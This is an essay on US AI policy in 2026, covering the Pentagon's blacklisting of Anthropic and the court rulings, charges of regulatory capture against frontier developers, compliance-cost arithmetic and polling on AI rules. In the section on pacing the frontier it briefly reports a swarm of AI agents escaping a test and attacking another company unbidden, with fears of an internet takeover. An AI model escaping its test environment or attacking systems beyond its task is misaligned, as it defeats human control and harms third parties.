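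Distrust of speech rules can spread to weapons testing because people call both "safety". Suppose a voter has heard of ten AI safety measures, four of which restricted lawful speech. If she knows only that a senator has proposed another, she can reasonably put the chance that it restricts speech at about 40 per cent. If she then reads the bill and learns that it only requires testing whether AI models help with biological weapons, she should lower her estimate to nearly zero, since none of the four measures that restricted speech was of that kind.

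The new names may help by giving such voters a narrower label. But "security" will attract the same suspicion if officials use the term for political ends, as Lutnick had already accused his predecessors of doing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Trump administration's own security reasons came under suspicion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive,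 Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government had never before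 designated an American company such a risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Each side accused the other of using a pretext. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's talk of ethics hid its true objective, "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". White House officials had separately accused the company of seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each law the Pentagon had relied on, and told the courts that the Pentagon was using security as a pretext to punish its views.

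### How courts test a stated reason

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the leading American example of judges disbelieving a stated reason. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But documents showed that Ross had started working on the question soon after taking office in 2017, and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it, trying immigration officials and the Department of Homeland Security without success. The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the attorney general.

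Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a five-to-four majority that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived". He added that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The Court sent the decision back to Ross, and the administration soon dropped the question. But the Court held that the Constitution allows a citizenship question and that the evidence could have supported asking one, so it kept Ross's sincerity separate from the merits of his decision. The justices did not say what his real reason was, and Roberts cautioned that a court cannot reject a decision merely because the official also had unstated reasons.

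Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco applied a different test to the Pentagon on 27 August 2026. Under the First Amendment, a company that alleges retaliation has to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. Officials must then prove that they would have done the same anyway. The test is practical for mixed motives like the FBI's in its case against Apple, because the judge does not have to identify one true reason.

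The timing weakened the Pentagon's case. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and Lin found no official who had called the company a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. The punishment came a day after Amodei's statement.

Officials had also discussed their reasons at length. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation, complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hostile remarks do not always decide such a case. An appeals court had recently rejected a retaliation claim by a government employees' union, where the hostile remarks appeared in talking points that accompanied an executive order. Lin distinguished that case because here the remarks were part of the orders themselves.

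Hegseth skipped steps that the law requires. Before designating a supplier, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures would not work, and must explain to Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth announced the designation three days before the date on Michael's memo, and he discussed no alternatives in his letters to Congress.

The measures also went far beyond the danger the Pentagon said it feared, that Anthropic might secretly sabotage military systems. Trump's order covered agencies with no military role, and Hegseth's covered private business unrelated to defence. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, but the company gave evidence that it can't reach or change a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not dispute this.

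Finally, officials had not acted as if they believed in the danger. Hegseth called Anthropic a threat three days after threatening to treat its model, Claude, as essential to national security. Two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

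Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated, and that the designation was also unlawful apart from the retaliation. I find her reasoning convincing about the blacklist, which is hard to explain as protection against sabotage, but it does not show that the original disagreement was a pretext. A military commander could sincerely object to a supplier that restricts how he uses its product. As MeriTalk noted, the ruling left the Pentagon free to lawfully choose another supplier.

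### Deference on national security

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

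The main difference from Lin's ruling is deference, which means accepting an official's judgment unless it is clearly unreasonable. Judges defer most on national security, where officials know more and mistakes can kill people. When the same three judges refused in April to suspend the designation, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's access to AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes that passage and reports that Katsas considered balancing risks from new technology part of the defence secretary's job.

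Lin deferred too, but she wanted some evidence that Anthropic in particular might commit sabotage. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explains that the majority in Washington accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk. Every AI company can influence the models it trains, so this argument justifies singling out Anthropic only if the Pentagon has reason to distrust it more than the others. The only such reason Lin saw in the record was that Anthropic had argued with the government in public.

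The difference between the two statutes doesn't fully explain the opposite results. Anthropic accused the Pentagon of retaliation in both cases, and the majority in Washington found no breach of the Constitution. The company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

The more a court defers to the government, the less the public can learn about motive from its approval. A judge who asks only whether a reasonable defence secretary could have seen a risk may uphold a decision that the actual secretary made out of anger. The Pentagon's win therefore gives people who already distrust it little reason to change their minds, although the ruling is evidence that the security concern was not absurd.

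Distrust of the designation extended beyond the administration's usual opponents. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation both joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Anthropic. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults and found that people across party lines praised Anthropic's refusal. Some took the blacklisting as proof that the company was right. But the pollsters had described the refusal and the blacklisting without giving the Pentagon's reasons, so the answers probably understate support for the Pentagon.

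### Export controls on two models

Officials can also act too quickly for a court to review their reasons in time. In June 2026 Trump issued an order for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events and concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

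The evidence is mixed under the courts' tests. The timing is suspicious because the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic only about a week earlier (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The procedure is also suspicious because officials had told companies that the new arrangement would be voluntary. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about powerful models generally and were not only pursuing a critic.

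OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order. To tell whether Anthropic was being punished, outsiders would need to know how dangerous each company's models were and whether Anthropic had already turned down a request. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing arrangement. If it published its criteria for holding back a model, people could check whether it treats its critics and friends alike.

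## Do AI safety rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Although Anthropic was the accuser in its dispute with the Pentagon, in most arguments over AI rules it is among the accused, along with other frontier developers that have asked governments to regulate them. The charge of regulatory capture against these companies became common in May 2023. That month, Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A day after the statement, the research and teaching group fast.ai replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the industry leaders who signed it had proposed measures that "would further cement their power".

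### The case against the companies

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, said on a podcast, "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). He meant a barrier that would keep out anyone without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". Martin Casado, a partner in the same firm, told a Senate forum that policies letting a few large corporations dictate the future of AI were "among the most dangerous risks for the American people".

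Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught Altman at Stanford, said in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were spreading fear of extinction for that reason (quoted in Business Insider). He meant open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Such models undercut companies that charge for access to theirs. Developers of open-weight models can't recall a copy or watch how people use it, so a law that required either would shut them out however much they were willing to spend. Ng told the same interviewer that he favoured "thoughtful regulation" but thought licensing was a "colossally dumb idea" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

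By August 2026 David Sacks was making the charge against Anthropic in particular. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes his claim that Amodei uses fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences and is known for long queues, and Sacks predicted that models would queue for approval in the same way. He also said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

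These accusations form one account, which doesn't require anyone to lie about the danger. The leading companies fear cheap competitors, and a rule that costs every company the same amount hurts the cheap ones most. Public alarm makes the rule possible. Legislators who know little about AI then ask the leading companies how to write it, which is why R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes incumbents as often writing regulation as well as benefiting from it.

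### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in 1983. Some towns and counties in the American South banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they had no legal competitors on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers could give politicians money, without the two groups ever having to meet.

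Andreessen (2023) applied the idea to AI in an essay that June. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are executives who expect to profit from regulation. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he wrote (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to restrain banks that were too big to fail, but the biggest banks grew even bigger after it passed. The example is weaker than he makes it sound, because JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America had already taken over large rivals during the 2008 crisis, two years before Congress passed the Act.

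Yandle's theory helps explain why some rules pass. It can't be used to judge whether a particular rule is good, since a Sunday ban might reduce drinking and enrich bootleggers at once, but it is a reason to look closely at the form a rule takes. In 1979 American regulators required new coal-fired power stations to remove much of the sulphur from their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Eastern mining companies wanted to keep selling their high-sulphur coal, and the rule removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. A plain limit on emissions would have let power stations choose the cheaper way to meet it.

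The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory fits AI awkwardly in one respect, because Amodei could be both the Baptist, who sincerely believes in a rule, and the bootlegger, who gains from it. Evidence that he is sincere would then not rule out that he stands to gain.

### What a rule costs companies of different sizes

Suppose complying with a safety law costs any AI company $10 million a year for staff, lawyers and outside testers. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first if the law covers every company and then if it exempts those with revenue below $500 million. The last row uses the annualized revenue that Kahn reports for Anthropic in August 2026.

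| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | nothing |
| $499 million | 2% | nothing |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The law would probably put the smallest company out of business and barely affect the largest if it had no exemption. Under the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and gains a slight advantage. Amodei used this point in his August reply to Sacks, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Lawfare also notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to spare companies not working at the frontier.

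If a law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, one that grows from $499 million to $500 million suddenly owes $10 million, a fifth of its profit if its profit margin is 10 per cent. It might put off growing, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. The law can reduce this problem by phasing in the duties. The harder problem is that a small company may build something dangerous, and legislators who exempt it to protect competition accept that risk.

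Companies that want to challenge the leaders directly can't use the exemption for long, but $10 million is a minor expense for them. It would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises a similar estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander, that safety rules add at most 1 or 2 per cent to training costs. The companies most at risk from a badly designed law are therefore those that are too big for the exemption but don't have a frontier developer's income.

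The best evidence that a well-meant technology rule can favour incumbents comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law enforced from May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big ones, and a standard measure of concentration rose by 17 per cent, largely because suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found a larger effect on phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation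 of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half.

These studies support Andreessen's claim about the economic effects of regulation better than his claim about companies' motives. Google and Facebook gained on their competitors under the GDPR, which the big American technology companies had lobbied to weaken. The GDPR also covers companies of nearly every size, while an AI law with a $500 million threshold would not put the same burden on a two-person app developer.

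### Licences, tests and published plans

Writing and publishing a required safety plan takes mostly staff time, and the company can sell its product in the meantime, so disclosure is the least useful of these measures for keeping competitors out of the market. A company that breaks its published promises can still face lawsuits, though, and a lawsuit is a greater threat to a small company.

Testing costs more, and companies have to pay for it again with each new model. If the law requires results before release, testing also delays the release, which matters more to a new company than the fee does. A start-up with $40 million in the bank, spending of $5 million a month and no other product would use up half its money during a four-month wait. An incumbent can keep selling last year's model while it waits. This part of Sacks's complaint about queues is sound, and the remedy is to give testers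 a deadline and enough staff.

Besides causing delay, a licence gives officials the power to refuse a company, and an established company usually knows those officials better than a newcomer does. Exempting small companies only postpones this problem, because a newcomer loses the exemption just as it begins to threaten the leading companies.

Amodei's own proposals have moved in this direction. In June 2026 he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves too slowly for AI. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he wanted outside testers to check every model above a computing threshold for its ability to help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research. The government could then block an unsafe release. He compared this with the work of the Federal Aviation Administration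 (FAA). A power to block releases has much the same effect as a licensing requirement.

American aviation has had both kinds of regulation. Stigler criticised the board that decided who could fly which routes, because it had admitted no new trunk airline since 1938. The FAA checks whether aircraft are safe. Congress phased out the board's control over routes from 1978 but kept the FAA, and new airlines soon entered. So a government can require safety approval without protecting incumbents from competition. But the FAA later became too lenient towards an incumbent. It let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that AI regulators would become too lenient in the same way.

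### A threshold the leaders can pass under

A law can use computing power as well as revenue to decide which companies it covers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those that also have revenue above $500 million. Legislators chose computing power because developers can estimate it before training and because, for years, the most capable models took the most computation to train.

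That second reason no longer always holds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high.

If one company trained the world's best model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a less efficient rival used 2 × 10^26 to train a worse one, a law that required testing for each model above 10^26 would apply only to the rival's model. This would favour the leader even if nobody had planned it. California's law has less of this problem because it covers any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold, although some of its duties still apply model by model.

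Legislators could set a lower compute threshold, as the EU did at 10^25 operations, but it would eventually cover small companies too as efficient methods spread. They could rely on revenue alone, which would easily cover Anthropic but miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Or they could measure what a model can do, but this would require at least a short test of any model that might qualify, and some companies that turn out to be exempt would bear the cost. It seems best to combine a revenue threshold that exempts small companies with a capability test that identifies which models need close attention.

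### What companies have lobbied for

In the available record of their lobbying, most of it from before 2026, frontier developers have more often tried to weaken or avoid strict rules than to get them passed. This is evidence against the claim that they mainly want such rules to protect themselves from competitors.

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and deliberately did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts named agenda-setting most often, followed by direct advocacy (13 interviews), influence over academic research (10) and the management of information (9), such as withholding details of how a company trained its model. They mentioned officials' deference to technical expertise and social status in seven interviews, and the industry's influence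 over the media in seven. One European expert described companies trying to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A threshold can protect small companies, but a large company that helps set it can also use it to avoid regulation.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted it. One thought developers had not yet made enough money from AI to have a position worth defending. This was a fair point in early 2024, but it is weak when applied to a company with revenue of $65 billion a year. The other said building regulatory barriers made no sense with "billion-dollar training runs", since the expense already kept most people out. That is still a good argument about rivals who train from scratch, but it applies less to the competitors Ng had in mind, who build on somebody else's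 open-weight model.

A former congressional staff member gave a more plausible account of how a company might gain, which is by asking the government to require what the company already does. It would then spend nothing extra, while competitors would have to meet its standard. Such a rule might improve safety, and the company might fully believe in it.

Two years later Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence over AI regulation and found 249 instances of 27 types. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with capture, and these supplied 79 of the instances. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second, so the choice of articles strongly affects the results.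 The study also counts disregard of existing copyright and privacy law, which many people would call lawbreaking rather than capture. The two people coding each article chose exactly the same types for only 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their differences.

The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in only 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15. Birhane and colleagues list eleven recurring justifications, including national interest, competitiveness and self-regulation, and none of them is that AI is too dangerous for small companies to build. This sample therefore contains little evidence that the leading developers were using fear to obtain strict rules between October 2023 and March 2025, when the Reuters articles appeared.

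Companies sometimes ask for rules in public and resist them in private. In June 2023, a month after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's strictest category. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. This behaviour damages trust in a company's warnings, but it doesn't fit the usual charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted heavy regulation to shut out competitors would have lobbied to put general-purpose models in the strictest category.

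Anthropic is harder to judge from this record because its most demanding proposals date from 2026. An industry can lobby mainly against rules while one company in it seeks a rule that suits its own interests.

### The call to pace the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, is the best test of these suspicions so far. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

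His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to do this at once and asked governments to require it of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

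A sincere executive would have reason to write that phrase, though critics can read it as a confession. Suppose each of two companies would gladly give up $1 billion to make AI safer, but would lose $10 billion of business if it slowed down and the other did not. Neither will slow down alone, so each will ask for a rule that binds both, as would a company that wanted to preserve its market position.

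Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed new terms for it. The company had been profitable for two quarters in a row, was preparing to go public, and was telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf argued that Amodei wants governments to require the testing that Anthropic already does, as the former congressional staff member had predicted. Karpf (2026) made the objection more general in his blog post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

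His proof is that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Going public is relevant because new shareholders may press for faster growth, but selling shares doesn't in itself make a model more dangerous. Delaying a training run would be a better test of how worried Amodei is, and Anthropic did announce such a delay in November.

Karpf is more persuasive about the evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic would depend on the company for access and would see colleagues earning far more for similar work. He argues that either the evaluators would eventually apply for jobs there or the company's own staff would outmatch them. He compares the arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. This criticism applies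 even if the proposal gives Anthropic no advantage over its competitors, because weak supervision would suit all of them.

Alexander (2026) answered the general accusation a month later in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He calls the stories about hype, distraction and capture "clearly false", for three reasons.

He begins with experts outside the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at the main AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with Yann LeCun for the methods behind modern AI, now spend much of their time warning about this danger. LeCun, who runs an AI company, isn't worried. Several employees have also left AI companies to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo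 quit OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander overstates some of this. Hinton was not always independent, since he worked at Google until he left to speak freely, and people who resign to warn the public are naturally worried. But the survey does not depend on resignations, and it is enough to show that fear of AI did not begin as a company's sales pitch.

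He then shows that Amodei held these views before Anthropic was founded in 2021. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei debated the danger of superintelligent AI with other people who worried about it. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race and hoped developers would cooperate. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories, an idea close to the second step of the 2026 plan. This is strong evidence against the claim that Amodei invented the danger, or the remedy, to protect Anthropic.

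Alexander's last argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A company that calls its product a possible threat to civilisation invites officials to restrict it. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, which gives the argument some support. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, so this is the weakest of his three arguments.

All three arguments concern the danger and the speaker's sincerity, not whether the proposed rule is a good one. Karpf's agreement that Amodei means what he says doesn't settle that either, because a sincere person can propose a self-serving rule without noticing it. Linda Babcock and colleagues demonstrated something similar in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement. When people learned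 which side they were on before reading the papers, 28 per cent of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. Those who knew their side beforehand had interpreted the same evidence in that side's favour, even though the experimenters paid them for accurately predicting what a judge would award. An executive who has spent years building a company's safety procedures may likewise sincerely conclude that the law should require those procedures.

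Who benefits from a limit on progress depends on its details. For example, the leading company's model might score 100 on some scale of capability and a rival's 90. Without a rule, the leader would gain 15 points in the next year and the rival 30, putting the rival ahead by 120 to 115. A rule that let each company gain only 10 points would keep the leader ahead by 110 to 100, while a ceiling of 110 for everyone would let the rival catch up. Both rules would hold the best model to 110 that year, but only the first would protect the leader's position.

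In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He conceded "a real tension" in Anthropic's position, because he thinks a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. A ceiling that let rivals catch up would be good evidence that he was not trying to preserve Anthropic's lead. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

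### Danger as advertising

Some critics accuse Anthropic in particular of using safety arguments as marketing. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department, which "is called 'existential risk.'" Quartz was gentler, saying that one of Amodei's earlier essays also reads as "a positioning statement".

Some investors in the industry think the warnings are bad advertising. In August 2026 Gavin Baker complained on a podcast that Amodei was turning the public against AI, which had added to opposition to new data centres and made business harder. He wanted a more positive image. Amodei answered that the public's hostility was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. An investor would have little reason to ask for fewer warnings if they were good advertising.

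Baker's complaint does not settle whether the warnings work as marketing, because the same frightening essay may repel a family living beside a proposed data centre and appeal to a bank choosing a coding tool. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, so the warnings evidently did not drive business customers away. But Kahn attributes the growth partly to demand for its coding tools, which customers can judge by using them. To test the marketing charge properly, someone would need to show comparable buyers the same product, with the warning for one group and without it for the other, and see which group paid more.

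Even a sincere warning is hard to separate from advertising. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Customers who read an honest report of the danger therefore also learn that the model is good at finding flaws.

### The accusers' own interests

Many people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture also have money at stake. Andreessen and Casado invest in start-ups that would have to obey new rules, Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Ng runs a fund that builds AI companies. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture for this reason, and cite Andreessen among their examples. Casado's statement to the Senate forum gives a concrete reason for caution, because in it he assured senators that the industry had "now solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their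 conclusions. The industry had not solved it then and still has not.

Yandle's theory also applies to opponents of regulation. Programmers who believe that everyone should be free to study and share software make a moral case against it, and investors who would profit without it fund the opposition. Birhane and colleagues mention a political fund, backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

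Their interest is a reason to discount their word, as with Amodei, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of a fixed cost. Not every accuser wants less regulation, either. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, and asks only that Anthropic and OpenAI not design the regulation.

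## What suspicion does to public support

Many Americans seem to share Noah's position. In 2026 surveys, large majorities distrusted the people who run AI companies and wanted the government to restrain those companies. People who accuse the companies of seeking regulatory capture hope this distrust will turn the public against the rules the companies propose. The polls show little sign that this has happened on a large scale, although none of them tests it properly.

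### Distrust and support in the same polls

Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 American adults between 13 and 15 September, just after Amodei called for slower development. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. About two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent to continue it.

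Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the doubters a "loud minority". That seems fair, though the pollsters surveyed people in a week when the warnings were all over the news. The published totals also don't show what the doubters think of the danger, and someone can believe Amodei's warnings are a sales pitch and still be afraid of AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 per cent had "not so much". It also found that 86 per cent supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent opposed it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24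 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

These two majorities must overlap. Even if all of the 14 per cent who did not support the standards distrusted the leaders, 60 per cent of the public would both distrust the leaders and support the standards. That is about four fifths of the people who distrust the leaders.

People can distrust a company's leaders without being suspicious of a rule. The survey that comes nearest to asking about the capture charge is one from June 2026, in which the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 per cent said the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, an answer whose wording mentioned shaping regulations to favour established firms. Nine per cent said the proposals were mainly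 meant to protect the public, 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and 33 per cent did not know enough to say.

More people suspected the companies' proposed rules (43 per cent) than their warnings (26 per cent, in the Politico poll). The exact gap means little, because different pollsters asked the questions three months apart and offered different answer options. But a gap in this direction is what one would expect if many people agree with Karpf that the warnings are sincere and the proposed rules are self-serving.

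The same Verasight respondents wanted rules. Eighty-nine per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, the same share supported a requirement to publish the results of safety tests, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky system. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 74 per cent of those who suspected the companies' proposals supported independent review.

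This rules out suspicion turning most people against regulation, but the loss of legitimacy could still be large. If every opponent of independent review was also suspicious of the companies, then support was 74 per cent among the suspicious and 100 per cent among everyone else. If no opponent was suspicious, support was 100 per cent among the suspicious and about 81 per cent among the rest. So support among the suspicious could be anywhere from 26 points lower to 19 points higher. Verasight could find the actual difference by cross-tabulating the answers it already holds, though that would not show that suspicion caused it.

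Some of this support is also weakly held. Verasight's figures for and against each rule add up to 100, so people who had never thought about the matter had to take a side. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, let people say they were unsure. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that 71 per cent supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13 per cent opposed it. Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. The institute often set a rule beside an argument against it, which is a tougher test than most pollsters use. But its summary of the sceptics' case lists lost benefits and competition with China, and omits the protection of incumbents.

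### What the parties disagree about

Democrats and Republicans differ more over how things are going than over particular rules. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. Overall, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, similarly led with the finding that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

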